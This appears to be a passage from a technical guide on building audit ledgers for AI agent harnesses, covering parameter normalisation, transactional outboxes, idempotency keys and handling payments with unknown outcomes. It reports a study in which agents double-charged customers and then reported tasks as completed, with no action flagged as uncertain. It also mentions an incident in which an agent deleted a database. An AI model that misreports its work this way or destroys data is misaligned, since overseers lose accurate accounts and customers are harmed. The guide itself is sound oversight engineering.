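A normaliser that removes too much makes different requests look the same. In one of Fatmi's examples, three versions of an email call produce the same hash even though one has a trailing space in the message and an extra empty field, because the normaliser drops both. This is harmless in an email, but a trailing space in a file name can identify a different file, and an empty value in an update request often means "erase this field". Faramesh normally carries out each normalised action only once, so if the standard form of a charge omitted the invoice number, a customer who owed 120.00 euros on each of two invoices would pay only one of them. Keys derived from an intent, which protect against repeated charges, carry the same risk.

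*Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), a proposal for naming agents, is more cautious. Its normaliser converts domain names to lower case, but it never adds or removes a port number, even a default one, because the port is part of the agent's identity. This suggests that normalisers in general should remove a difference only if the receiving system is known to ignore it.

What a name refers to can also change between the lookup and the call. Suppose the harness resolves "latest" to invoice 2291, and a colleague issues invoice 2304 a second later. If the harness sends "latest", the tool will charge for invoice 2304 while the ledger shows 2291. The harness should send the resolved identifier instead. *Provable Authority* adds a second check, in which the component that submits the payment to the payment network first recomputes the hash independently and compares it with the approved one. This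 detects changed parameters, but if the receiving service resolves a name itself, the check can't detect that the name now refers to something else. If a tool accepts only names, the harness can repeat the lookup just before the call to make a mismatch less likely, and read the identifier in the tool's reply to make one easier to notice.

Filling in defaults can copy secrets into the ledger. Even if the agent never saw the company's API token, a normaliser that expands the full request will pick it up from the connection settings. Qin and colleagues warn that AIRGuard's logs can contain file paths, tool arguments and details of the user's task, and recommend treating the logs as sensitive. For credentials, the ledger needs only an identifier for the token the harness used. Hashing does not protect a short secret such as a card number. An attacker who knows the first six and last four of 16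 digits has at most a million possibilities to try, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly.

A tool's parameters can also change. If the provider switches the "amount" field from euros to cents, an old normaliser will read 12000 as 12,000 euros. If the normaliser ignores fields it does not recognise, a new optional field causes a less visible error, because two calls that differ only in that field will have the same hash. The normaliser should stop at an unknown field, and the intent record should contain the version or hash of the tool's schema (its formal list of parameters).

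### Keeping the original

The harness should save the raw parameters alongside the normalised ones, because normalisation discards information and the normaliser may have bugs. If an engineer finds that the normaliser has been converting yen wrongly for a month, they can use the raw parameters to identify the affected calls and work out what the agent requested. The raw parameters also show whether the agent or the normaliser chose a value. Without them, a record of "card on file" could mean that the agent selected that card or that it left the field empty and the normaliser filled it in.

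Raw parameters can contain the same secrets as the expanded request. The harness should replace any credentials with references, mark each replacement, and keep the rest in a protected store.

An auditor needs the normaliser's version because a hash can be reproduced only with the rules used to create it. After an update, the same charge may have a different hash, and a search for the old hash will then miss later records. The auditor may also mistake the difference for tampering, particularly if the ledger uses hash chains. With the version number, the auditor can rerun the old normaliser to check an old record, or run the new one over all the raw parameters to make the records comparable.

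A version number is not enough if the normaliser relies on outside files. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for long-lived agents, uses a signed and versioned profile for this reason. The design's data format takes the meaning of field names from definition files on the web, so the profile lists the hash of each permitted file, and the normaliser rejects any others. The profile also limits the size and complexity of the input, because an attacker can construct data that takes an extremely long time to normalise. A billing harness could list the hashes of its currency table, environment names and tool schemas in a similar profile, and store the profile's hash in every intent record.

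## Writing the ledger and the database together with a transactional outbox

After the charge, the billing agent's second call marks invoice 2291 as paid in the company's own database, and the harness has to record that change in the ledger. The ledger should be on a separate system from the data, so the harness has to write to two systems that share no transaction. This is called a *dual write*. A crash can leave one write done and the other not, so the invoice could be marked as paid with no record of the change in the ledger.

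### What a crash leaves behind

The harness can write to the ledger first or make the change first. Both orders fail, in different ways:

| Moment of the failure | Ledger first, then invoice | Invoice first, then ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first write | Nothing has changed | Nothing has changed |
| During the first write, with the reply lost | The ledger may or may not have the record | The invoice may or may not be paid |
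| Between the two writes | The ledger shows a change that never happened | The invoice is paid and the ledger has no record |
| The database rejects the change, without a crash | The ledger is wrong until the harness adds a correction | Nothing has changed, and the harness can stop |
| The ledger rejects the record, without a crash | Nothing has changed, and the harness can stop | The record is missing until a retry succeeds |
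| After both writes, before the harness notes that it has finished | Both are right, but a restarted harness may repeat them | Both are right, but a restarted harness may repeat them |

The guidance site arc42 calls the two main errors ghost events and lost events. Separate intent and result records make ghost events less harmful, because an intent record describes only a planned change. But a crash just after the invoice update can still lose the result record.

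Some systems send the record from a callback that runs as soon as the database commits. *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* (Morling, 2024) warns against this commonly recommended approach because the process can die between the commit and the callback. A dual write can also go wrong without a crash. *Online Event Processing* (Kleppmann, Beresford and Svingen, 2019) describes two simultaneous updates to one record that reach the two systems in opposite orders. If one worker marks an invoice as paid while another marks it as disputed, the database may end with "disputed" and the ledger with "paid".

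### How many records a small gap loses

Suppose a worker process that serves many agents makes ten calls a second, and 5 milliseconds pass between the two writes of each call. The worker then spends 50 milliseconds of every second, or 5% of its time, between the two writes. If such workers crash twenty times a day in total, at random moments, the company would lose an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 record a day. The chance of losing at least one record on a given day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

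A single worker makes 864,000 calls a day, so an auditor who checks 1,000 of them at random has at best about a 0.1% chance of picking the one without a record. Shortening the gap can't eliminate the loss, though a gap of half a millisecond would reduce it to one record every ten days.

The estimate assumes that crashes are independent of load, but an overload may slow the ledger and crash the worker at the same time. If the gap grows to 50 milliseconds, the worker is exposed half the time, and twenty crashes lose ten records.

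### From distributed transactions to the outbox

The classical remedy is *two-phase commit*, in which a coordinator asks each database to prepare its part of the transaction and orders the commit only if all of them agree. This reduces availability. Pritchett calculated in *Base* (2008) that if two databases are each available 99.9% of the time, a transaction that needs both can run only about 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999), which adds 43 minutes of downtime a month. Kleppmann and colleagues point out that under XA, a standard for two-phase commit across different products, transactions block if the application fails during the prepare phase. Many products, including most search servers, do not support such transactions.

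In *Life beyond Distributed Transactions* (2007), Helland, who had spent years promoting distributed transactions, argued that developers of large systems do not rely on them. The alternative was to keep each transaction within one entity, such as an invoice, and to connect entities by messages that may arrive more than once.

Pritchett, an engineer at eBay, showed how to send such messages reliably. In the example, a sale adds a row to a transaction table, and the buyer's and seller's running totals are in another database. The transaction that adds the row also puts a message in a queue in the same database as the table, so the row and the message commit together. A separate program later reads the message and updates the totals.

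Richardson's *Pattern: Transactional outbox* divides this arrangement into a sender, a database, a message outbox and a message relay. Debezium, an open-source project that Gunnar Morling once led, supplies a ready-made relay. Debezium's *Outbox Event Router* documents this component, which works on changes captured from the outbox table. In July 2019, Confluent's *Change Data Capture with Debezium ft. Gunnar Morling* recommended using Debezium with an outbox.

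### The pattern step by step

The outbox is an ordinary table in the billing database. Before the call, the harness inserts intent record I-418 into it and commits. It then changes the invoice and inserts the result record in one transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE invoices
   SET status = 'paid'
 WHERE id = 2291 AND status = 'open';
-- continue only if exactly one row changed

INSERT INTO outbox (event_id, invoice_id, payload)
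VALUES ('R-418', 2291,
        '{"intent": "I-418", "change": "open to paid"}');

COMMIT;
```

The comment matters because the `UPDATE` succeeds without changing anything if a colleague has already marked the invoice as paid. A harness that doesn't check for this would record a change it did not make. The harness should instead roll back and insert a different result, such as "no change, invoice already paid".

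The relay is a separate process that repeats three steps. It reads undelivered events, sends them to the ledger, and marks each one after the ledger confirms that it has stored it:

```sql
SELECT event_id, payload
  FROM outbox
 WHERE delivered_at IS NULL
 ORDER BY created_at
 LIMIT 100;

-- send each event and wait for the ledger's confirmation

UPDATE outbox
   SET delivered_at = now()
 WHERE event_id = 'R-418';
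```

The pattern gives two guarantees. An event exists in the outbox if and only if the local change committed, because both belong to the same transaction. The relay then delivers every event at least once, provided it keeps running and nobody deletes the row first. Delivery has no time limit, so the ledger may lag behind the database by milliseconds or hours.

Because of the first guarantee, the harness can also recover if the connection drops during the commit and it doesn't know whether the transaction committed. It can repeat the whole transaction with the same event ID. If the first attempt committed, the second cannot, because the invoice is no longer open and the outbox already contains R-418. If the first attempt failed, the second makes the changes.

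Replication can weaken the guarantee. Many companies keep a standby copy of the database that is slightly behind the original. If the relay delivers R-418 and the original then fails before the standby has received the transaction, the ledger records a change that is missing from the remaining database. Waiting for the standby to confirm each commit prevents this but makes commits slower.

arc42 recommends a test in which engineers kill the service between the commit and the delivery in 1,000 runs and look for lost or ghost events. If they find none, the true failure rate at that point is probably below 0.3%. They should aim the kill at the gap, since a random kill would usually miss it.

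### Why the relay sends some events twice

The relay itself makes a dual write, because it delivers an event to one system and records its progress in another. If it crashes between the two writes, its own records don't show whether the ledger received the event. *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log* (Andreakis, 2026) proves that no change to the sender's bookkeeping can solve this.

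The proof uses a relay that delivers two events in turn and saves a checkpoint after each delivery. In one run the relay crashes just before the second delivery, and in the other it crashes just after that delivery but before saving the checkpoint. The checkpoint is 1 in both runs, and the database, its log, the outbox and the restart counter are also identical. Only the receiver's records differ. Any recovery rule that uses only the sender's data must therefore make the same choice in both runs. Resending the event duplicates it in the run where it was already delivered, and skipping it loses it in the run where it wasn't. Saving a checkpoint after every message reduces the number of events to resend, but the relay can still crash between any delivery and its checkpoint.

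Andreakis checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and the proof covers every rule of this kind. Earlier work, such as Masternak and Pobiega's *Model checking exactly-once* (2020), used a computer to explore the possible states of one outbox design. The results are good evidence for that design but cannot rule out a better one.

A relay for a ledger should resend. Andreakis notes that duplicates are easy to notice, whereas an omission can leave every monitoring screen green. The company also controls the receiving end, so it can make duplicates harmless by refusing any event ID that the ledger already contains:

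```sql
INSERT INTO ledger (event_id, payload)
VALUES ('R-418', '...')
ON CONFLICT (event_id) DO NOTHING;
```

The harness has to choose the ID once, inside the original transaction, because the check would miss duplicates if the relay generated a new ID for each attempt. Particular's messaging software also reuses the ID, so if its outbox sends a message twice, the receiver drops the second copy.

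Other programs may read the same events, for example one that keeps a running total of paid invoices. If that program added the same 120.00 euros twice, its total would be wrong. Pritchett's solution is for the program to keep a table of the transactions it has already applied. The program updates the total and this table in one transaction, and removes the message from the queue only after that transaction commits.

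Such a table grows, and a reader that deletes old IDs too early will accept an old event as new. Andreakis gives a rule for how long to keep them:

*T*(memory) > *T*(longest outage) + *T*(operator delay) + *T*(replay) + margin

If an outage lasts 12 hours, nobody reacts for another two, and replay takes three more, the reader must keep the IDs of processed messages for more than 17 hours. Some cloud queues detect duplicates for only five minutes, and Kafka, a widely used message broker, deletes an inactive sender's identity after a day by default. The ledger can detect duplicates for as long as it keeps its records, because each record contains its own ID.

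Morling prefers a different method for readers in general. Each event has a number that always increases, and the reader stores only the highest number it has seen and discards any event numbered at or below it. This saves space, but it is riskier for a ledger than using event IDs, because the reader will discard an event that arrives late as a duplicate.

### Order, and events that a relay can skip

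Readers may also need events in the right order. If the ledger receives "invoice refunded" before "invoice paid", a program that looks only at the latest record will treat the invoice as paid. arc42 warns that parallel relays can cause this unless one relay handles all events for the same invoice. Pritchett considers guaranteed ordering resource-intensive and often unnecessary, since a reader can reject an update whose timestamp is older than that of the update it already has. A ledger, however, should never reject a record for being late. It can accept records in any order and sort them by a position that the database assigned.

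Many outbox tables number their rows with a database sequence, and the relay records its position as the last number it delivered. *How Postgres sequences issues can impact your messaging guarantees* (Dudycz, 2022) shows how such a relay can lose events. The database assigns a number when a transaction inserts a row, but other programs can see the row only after the transaction commits, and transactions may commit out of numerical order. The relay can therefore move past a number before that row is visible, and then never deliver it.

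| Step | Event | Last number the relay has saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workers A, B and C insert rows 11, 12 and 13 | 10 |
| 2 | C commits first | 10 |
| 3 | The relay finds row 13 and delivers it | 13 |
| 4 | A and B commit | 13 |
| 5 | The relay asks for rows above 13 | 13 |

The relay never goes back for rows 11 and 12. A user described the same fault in a PostgreSQL mailing list thread, *Re: Can Postgres Not Do This Safely ?!?*. A program that copied new events every five minutes would permanently skip row 4999 if row 5000 committed first. The relay cannot simply wait for missing numbers, because the numbers taken by rolled-back transactions are never reused and leave permanent gaps.

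Dudycz discusses several repairs. A counter that every transaction has to lock produces numbers without gaps, but it forces all the transactions to run one after another, and Dudycz found this far too slow for an outbox. A relay can also wait at each gap until it is reasonably sure that the transaction has failed, though this is difficult to program correctly. The best of the polling solutions stores each row's transaction number and reads only rows from transactions older than the oldest one still running:

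```sql
SELECT transaction_id, position, payload
  FROM outbox
 WHERE (transaction_id, position) > (:last_tx, :last_pos)
   AND transaction_id < pg_snapshot_xmin(pg_current_snapshot())
 ORDER BY transaction_id, position
 LIMIT 100;
```

The relay has to sort by transaction number first. If it kept using the row number as its bookmark, an older transaction with a higher row number could still make it skip a younger one. The remaining disadvantage is that one long transaction holds up every later event.

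The simpler relay shown earlier, which uses a `delivered_at` column, does not skip late rows. They are still unmarked when they become visible, so the next query finds them. The relay may deliver them out of order and has to update every row, but this is a reasonable tradeoff for a ledger that accepts late records.

### Polling or reading the change log

A relay can poll the outbox table (query it at intervals) or read the log in which the database records every change for its own recovery.

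| | Polling the table | Reading the change log |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | Any SQL database | Needs a reader for the particular database |
| Delay | Up to one polling interval | Typically tens of milliseconds from Postgres to Kafka |
| Load | Repeated queries, which can cause spikes | No repeated queries |
| Order | Needs special care | Commit order |
| Software | A short program | A further component to run, update and secure |
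| During an outage | Unsent rows fill the table | The database has to keep old log files, which fill the disk |

Morling recommends reading the log whenever possible, mainly because it gives the correct order. Richardson, in *Pattern: Transaction log tailing*, describes this method as accurate but relatively obscure, and says that avoiding duplicates is tricky. According to Richardson's *Pattern: Polling publisher*, polling is widely supported but makes ordering difficult. A company that already runs Debezium should probably use it to read the log. For a billing harness that makes a few calls a second, polling with a delivery mark is enough, since a one-second delay does no harm.

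A relay that reads the log does not need stored outbox rows. A transaction can insert a row and delete it immediately, because both steps remain in the log. Postgres also has a function that writes a message to the log without any table, which Morling finds particularly appealing because nothing accumulates. Doing without stored rows suits ordinary notifications better than audit records. Engineers cannot list the undelivered events in SQL, and a harness that loses the reply to a commit cannot look for its result record. If somebody resets the relay's place in the log, there is no second copy to read.

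One alternative to the outbox table is for the relay to read changes to the invoices table itself. This needs no new code in the tool and captures changes that a developer forgot to record. But the captured change shows only that an invoice's status went from "open" to "paid", not the task, the agent's request or the authority for the payment.

In the other design, the harness first appends an event to a log, and the database then updates itself by reading that log. Kleppmann and colleagues favour this for keeping several systems consistent. Morling objects that a program may not see its own change straight away. This is a serious problem for agents, because an agent that checks the invoice just after settling it could find it still open and charge the customer again.

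### Running the relay

If the relay stops, the agent's work continues and undelivered events pile up. arc42 suggests monitoring the age of the oldest unsent row. At ten events a second, an hour's outage leaves 36,000 unsent rows. If events keep arriving at that rate, a relay that can deliver 50 a second shrinks the backlog by 40 a second and clears it in 15 minutes, while one that can deliver only 11 a second takes ten hours.

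Until the relay delivers an event, the only copy is in the database that the agent can change. If the agent deleted that database, as in the PocketOS incident, the most recent records would disappear with it, including the intent record for the deletion. The harness should therefore wait for the ledger to confirm the intent record before running any call that can destroy data. The wait adds a fraction of a second to a rare operation.

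Some events fail every time, for instance because the ledger limits the size of a record or does not recognise a new format version. A relay that insists on strict order will get stuck on the first of these. The usual solution is to retry with growing delays and then set the event aside in a *dead-letter queue*. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Digital Inventory of Cultural Heritage & Traditional Knowledge* (2026), which describes an AI pipeline with a transactional outbox, calculates the delay before retry *n* as

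*d*ₙ = min(*d*₀γⁿ, *d*ₘₐₓ)

With *d*₀ = 1 second, γ = 2 and a maximum of 60 seconds, the delays are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, then 60 seconds each time. After *M* retries, the event moves to the dead-letter queue, where operators can resend it after fixing the fault.

The pipeline's designers regard this work as delayed and never lost. But Andreakis counts each such event as an omission until somebody resolves it, and points out that moving an event to a separate queue is another dual write. According to *Message-Oriented Middleware Systems* (2026), a message broker that gives up on a message either drops it or sets it aside. For an audit ledger, it is safer to leave the event in the outbox table, mark it as failed, and send the ledger a small placeholder with the same intent number, so that an investigator can at least see that a record is missing.

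Table growth is easier to manage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured events in the Flight Recorder format at 476 bytes. At that size, ten events a second take up about 410 megabytes a day before indexes. Waldron warns in *The Transactional Outbox Pattern* that some databases handle frequent deletions badly, because deleted rows leave markers that slow later queries, and suggests flagging rows instead of deleting them. A team can also divide the table by day and drop a whole day at once, but only after the ledger has confirmed every event in it.

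### Whether the agent must stop when the ledger fails

A strict harness does nothing that it cannot record. In the agent runtime *L3M* (2026), a single process writes the log and stores each record before sending out anything the record authorises. If the log is unavailable, no tool call goes out. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) applies a similar rule in Crewroom, a desktop harness that logs side effects before they run. However, Crewroom counts a record as written once the operating system has received it, even if it is not yet on disk, whereas a database commit normally waits for the disk. A Crewroom record therefore survives a crash of the harness but may not survive a power cut.

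With an outbox, the company can keep this rule without stopping work whenever the ledger is down, because the harness needs only the billing database to save a record. If the billing database is down, the agent has to stop making charges, even if the payment provider is working, because the harness has nowhere to save the intent record. The agent could continue doing lookups, but later records would have no lookup result to refer to.

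The company still needs to limit the backlog, because a full disk would stop both the database and the agent. One workable policy is to send an alert after a minute's delay, halt destructive calls whenever the ledger is unreachable, and halt all side effects well before the disk is full. The right thresholds depend on how many recent records the company could accept losing if it lost the database.

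### The charge and the email

The transaction covers one database, so it protects only the invoice update among the billing agent's three calls. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that distributed tool calls and external services often share no transaction mechanism, so a process has to check or isolate their effects beforehand, or compensate for them afterwards.

Placing the charge between `BEGIN` and `COMMIT` does not help, since a rollback would erase the record of the charge without reversing the charge. The harness would also keep the invoice row locked until the provider responded.

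The harness can put a request for the receipt into the outbox, and a relay can then pass it to the mail provider. This ensures the request is not lost, but a crash after the provider accepts the email can lead to a second copy. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking AI-generated workflows, the outbox record is an admitted intent to perform the effect, and the call to the provider counts as fact only after the system has observed its result. *Cordon* (2026) uses the related term "effect outbox" for a store that holds outward actions until a check or an approval releases them. In either system, an outbox row is evidence that the company meant to send a receipt, but only the mail provider can confirm that it accepted one.

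## Recording calls to outside services whose outcome may be unknown

Suppose the harness sends the payment provider the request for 120.00 euros, which the outbox cannot cover, and gets no reply for 30 seconds. The request may have been lost, the provider may have charged the customer but its reply was lost, or the provider may still be processing the request. All three look the same from the harness, so it needs a way to record the outcome as unknown and a rule for what to do next.

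### The states of a call

The harness adds a record each time an external call changes state. It marks the call "intended", then "authorised", then "dispatched", and then "succeeded", "failed" or "unknown". An unknown call becomes "reconciled" once somebody finds out what happened. After a restart, the harness can read the latest record and continue from there.

| State | Latest record in the ledger | What a restarted harness does |
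|---|---|---|
| Intended | The agent's proposal, without a policy decision | Runs the policy check. Nothing has left the harness |
| Authorised | The decision, final parameters and idempotency key | Checks that the authority is still valid, then sends the request |
| Dispatched | A mark written just before sending | Changes the state to unknown |
| Succeeded | The provider's reply and reference number | Gives the agent the saved result and sends nothing |
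| Failed | A definite refusal | Gives the agent the refusal. A corrected request needs a new intent record |
| Unknown | A timeout, a dropped connection or an ambiguous error | Repeats the request with the same key, or looks for the effect at the provider |
| Reconciled | What the provider's records show, with a link to the unknown result | Continues from the established outcome |

A crash can also happen after the dispatch mark is written but before the request is sent, so "dispatched" means only that the request may have been sent. The mark is still worth an extra write, because without it the harness cannot identify calls that certainly did not run. Crewroom, the desktop harness that Joshi describes, has this problem and, after a crash, labels both calls that never started and calls that the crash interrupted "outcome unknown". In a billing system, somebody would then have to ask the provider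 about charges that the system never sent.

A call may still take effect after the user cancels it. When Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in Crewroom's one-shot mode, the harness immediately reported the result as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect in all three trials.

The harness also needs to distinguish between error replies, because only some of them mean that the call failed. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a 400 error for a missing parameter is a definite failure, and so is a refusal for sending too many requests. A 409 can mean that an earlier request with the same key is still running, in which case the harness should wait and repeat the request unchanged. Stripe tells its customers to treat the outcome of a 500 as indeterminate, since the operation may have had side effects before the error.

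### Why the intent has to reach the disk first

Databases solve a similar problem with a *write-ahead log*. Before a database changes its stored data, it writes a description of the change to a log and waits until the log is on disk. After a crash, it reads the log and completes or reverses any unfinished changes. The harness likewise saves an intent record before it acts, but the record alone doesn't complete or reverse an unfinished action. If the harness sent the charge before saving the intent, a crash could leave a charge with no record, and nobody would know to look for it.

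As with any dual write, a crash can still leave an intent record for a charge that never happened. *Transactions prevent; convergence repairs*, a UT Austin lecture, recommends checking the state of the service after a restart and acting on that instead of running the plan again.

A database log contains enough information to redo or undo each change. An intent record for a charge contains neither the charge's outcome nor a way to reverse it, so the harness has to check whether the charge went through. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agents in general, whose actions can be arbitrary code with no standard way to reverse them.

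LogAct, a system built at Meta, records an agent's intended action and its safety checkers' votes in a durable log before running the action. After a crash, the agent reads the log, writes small programs to examine its environment, and works out how far the interrupted action got. In a test that involved computing file checksums, the agent resumed without repeating any work. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they cannot guarantee a clean recovery, because it depends on the model's judgement. Files also stay in place while the agent examines them, but a payment request may still be in transit when the agent checks whether it succeeded.

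Even systems with a suitable log may run a step before its log entry is saved. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* documents a tool for long-running programs that, by default, starts saving a checkpoint and runs the step without waiting for the save to finish. If the step is interrupted, the tool runs it again. A stricter setting waits for the checkpoint and reports an interrupted step as an error instead of repeating it. AWS recommends this setting for card charges on services without idempotency keys. It also recommends turning off automatic retries in this case, because the setting prevents a step from repeating only within a single attempt, and a retry would start another.

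### A timeout with and without a key

An idempotency key lets the harness repeat a request without first finding out whether the first attempt succeeded. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that once Stripe starts executing a request, it saves the status code and body of the reply under the key. A later request with the same key gets the saved reply, or an error if its parameters differ from the original's.

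Suppose the billing agent's first request is stuck in the network for 90 seconds, and the harness gives up after 30:

| Time | Event | Charged without a key | Charged with the key `invoice-2291-charge` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The harness saves I-417 and sends the request | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 09:14:32 | The harness stops waiting and records "unknown" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 09:14:40 | The agent lists the customer's charges and finds none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
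| 09:14:45 | The harness sends the request again | 120.00 | 120.00 |
| 09:15:32 | The first request reaches the provider | 240.00 | 120.00 |

In both cases, the agent checked before repeating the charge, and the list it checked was correct at the time. If the provider had made the charge at once and only the reply had gone missing, the same check would have found the charge, and the agent would not have sent a second request. With the key, the order in which the two requests arrive doesn't matter, because the provider carries out one and answers the other with its saved reply.

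The key also survives a crash of the harness at 09:14:35, because I-417 contains it.

### LIMBO: how often agents repeat an action

Li (2026) of Microsoft measured how agents behave in such situations in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* Li built a test environment called LIMBO with six simulated services, for social media posts, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployments. Nine models carried out ordinary tasks, such as billing several customers and then notifying the finance department. Every task included an instruction to perform each action exactly once.

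During the tasks, LIMBO produced twelve kinds of fault, including lost requests, lost replies, batches that stopped halfway, late requests and requests that the network delivered twice. Agents saw the same timeout whether or not the service had acted. Li took this idea from Sun's *Did it happen?* (2026), in which five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. The grading program compared each of the 25,930 episodes with a ledger of the effects the services had committed. A charge the agent made twice and then refunded still counted as a duplicate.

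The results depended heavily on whether an immediate check could reveal what had happened:

| Fault | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models | Can an immediate check settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% | Yes |
| The service acted, then returned a 500 error | 8% | 47% | Yes |
| The request was still in flight at the timeout | 56% | 70–71% | No |
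| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% | No, and no error appears |

Li left the ninth model out of the pooled figures because it had completed only 87% of its episodes. When the request had never run, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and made duplicates in 0.6%, so the low rates in the first row do not come from agents refusing to retry.

In 123 episodes where the original request took effect after the timeout, the agent waited at least a minute before retrying, and it created a duplicate every time. Nearly all of these episodes involved services whose lists are slow to show changes. The agents allowed for the documented lag but counted it from the timeout, when the original request had not yet taken effect.

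#### Two propositions about checking and keys

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Imagine two worlds in which a charge without a key has just timed out. In one, the request is gone for good. In the other, it will take effect after a delay δ. An agent that always completes the task has to send the charge again in the first world, within some time *T*. If the provider's list lags by λ, everything the agent can read stays the same in both worlds until time δ + λ. So whenever

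δ > *T* + λ

the agent also sends the charge again in the second world, and the original then arrives as well. For example, an agent that always finishes within ten minutes, using a list that is two minutes behind, will charge twice if the original takes more than twelve. Andreakis's proof about the outbox relay has the same form, and in neither case would a more intelligent sender help.

The proof's one exception is a service that guarantees no request takes longer than Δ. The agent can then wait for Δ + λ and check the outcome. Few services publish such a limit.

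The second proposition is that keys are enough to make a request take effect exactly once. Every copy of the request has the same key, including the one still in flight and any that the network duplicates, so at most one copy takes effect. Repeating the request until a reply arrives ensures that at least one does. This assumes that the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped.

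#### Keys, waiting and better models

In LIMBO's normal setup, only billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys. Li then added an optional key to every write that was not already idempotent. Four models used the keys in 98% of episodes without further prompting, and their duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

Li also had a wrapper around the tools enforce a wait before any repeated request. One test used a fixed delay of 90 seconds and the other used delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours:

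| Method | Exactly-once success, fixed delay | Exactly-once success, variable delays | Mean simulated time per task, variable delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special handling | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait five minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, with a wrapper that adds missing ones | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

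Waiting is the better method if the delay is short and known. A two-minute wait was enough for the fixed delay and added less than a minute per task compared with no special handling. But if some requests take hours, waiting is slow and unreliable.

The remaining failures with keys came from how the agents used them. Agents reused the original key for 432 late requests and caused no duplicates. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these cases ended in a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both produced a duplicate.

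Li estimates that the model accounts for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates when an immediate check can show whether the call took effect, and that the service's interface accounts for 81% when it cannot. The harness made little difference, with duplicate rates between 27% and 30% for GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, and 26% for a minimal harness. Adding a wrapper below the model that silently repeated failed requests reduced exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because every lost reply led to a duplicate before any result reached the model.

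In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. In 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. Someone who relied on these reports would have had no reason to look for a second charge, so the harness should never close a call whose outcome is unknown based only on the agent's report.

LIMBO's services are simulated, and Li chose the range of delays. The percentages also describe what happens after a fault. Faults are much rarer in normal operation, so the percentages do not predict how many customers a real billing agent would charge twice. After registering the study plan, Li added the tests of waiting and of keys on every write, and labels them exploratory. The proof is stronger evidence for using keys than these percentages are, because it doesn't depend on the simulation.

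#### Checking before a retry

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a wrapper that checks whether an action took effect before repeating it. At the highest fault level, agents without the wrapper caused duplicates in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other, compared with 20% on both with it. The study used one model and 25 runs per setting. Its prompt told the unwrapped agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys, which makes the wrapper look more useful than it would be for a model that checks by itself. In Li's tests, a similar wrapper hardly changed the results of the frontier models.

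In a separate comparison by Mansoor and colleagues, a version that checked but never retried produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, against 28% for the version that checked and retried if necessary. The version that never retried also completed slightly more tasks. The samples are small, but the result fits Li's proof, since each retry can create a duplicate if the check has missed something.

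A good check also has to examine the call's whole effect. In one task, an invoice row could exist without all its required fields, so a check for the row alone would have accepted an incomplete write.

### One key per intent

The harness should create the key when it writes the intent record, send that key with every attempt, including those after a restart, and overwrite any key the model supplies. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) reports from a pilot study that identifiers supplied by the model do not reliably prevent duplicates. IdempotencyBench, a test by Gopnal Swamy that Li cites, gave a similar result with scripted agents. Their keys protected against duplicates only if the keys stayed the same across retries.

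Some designs compute the key from the request instead. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends hashing the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the body of the request. The harness can then recreate the key even if it has lost its records. But if the agent rewords the receipt before trying again, the hash changes and the customer gets two emails. Conversely, if a customer orders two identical credit packs for 120.00 euros in one task, both charges have the same hash, and the provider will treat the second as a repeat. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* warns that identifying writes by their content can suppress legitimate writes in this way.

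Mansoor and colleagues include a time interval in their hash, but this doesn't solve the problem. If the interval is one minute, an attempt at 09:14:58 and its retry at 09:15:03 have different keys. A harness that saves its intents first can use a random key instead of computing one, because the ledger still has the key after a crash.

The rule does not cover the case where the agent restarts, sees that invoice 2291 is still open, and proposes a new charge. The harness would create a new intent with a new key, and the provider would have no reason to connect it with the first. The harness should search the ledger for an earlier intent to collect the same invoice, and refuse the new one if the earlier call succeeded or is still unresolved. *Mnemosyne* describes an agent that tries to pay a hotel deposit twice by changing only the provider's key. The system rejects the second payment or refers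 it for reconciliation, because both payments are for the same payment obligation.

If the bank definitely declines the card and the customer offers another, the harness needs a new intent and a new key because the parameters have changed. Stripe advises first confirming that the original operation did not succeed and is not still running.

The key must also reach the provider. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout protocol with two interfaces. The web interface requires a key for any operation that changes a checkout. The interface for MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, has a field for the key but does not require it. In the paper's formal model, replaying a valid request without a key can repeat both the payment and the order. A team that puts an MCP tool in front of a payment service should check that the tool passes the key to the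 service.

### When a key expires or returns an old error

An idempotency key prevents duplicate charges only while the provider stores it. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API, and version 2 has a 30-day window. After Stripe deletes a key, a retry that uses it can charge the customer again. A draft internet standard for idempotency keys lets each service decide how long to keep them. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that the draft gives clients no way to check that their retries fit within that period.

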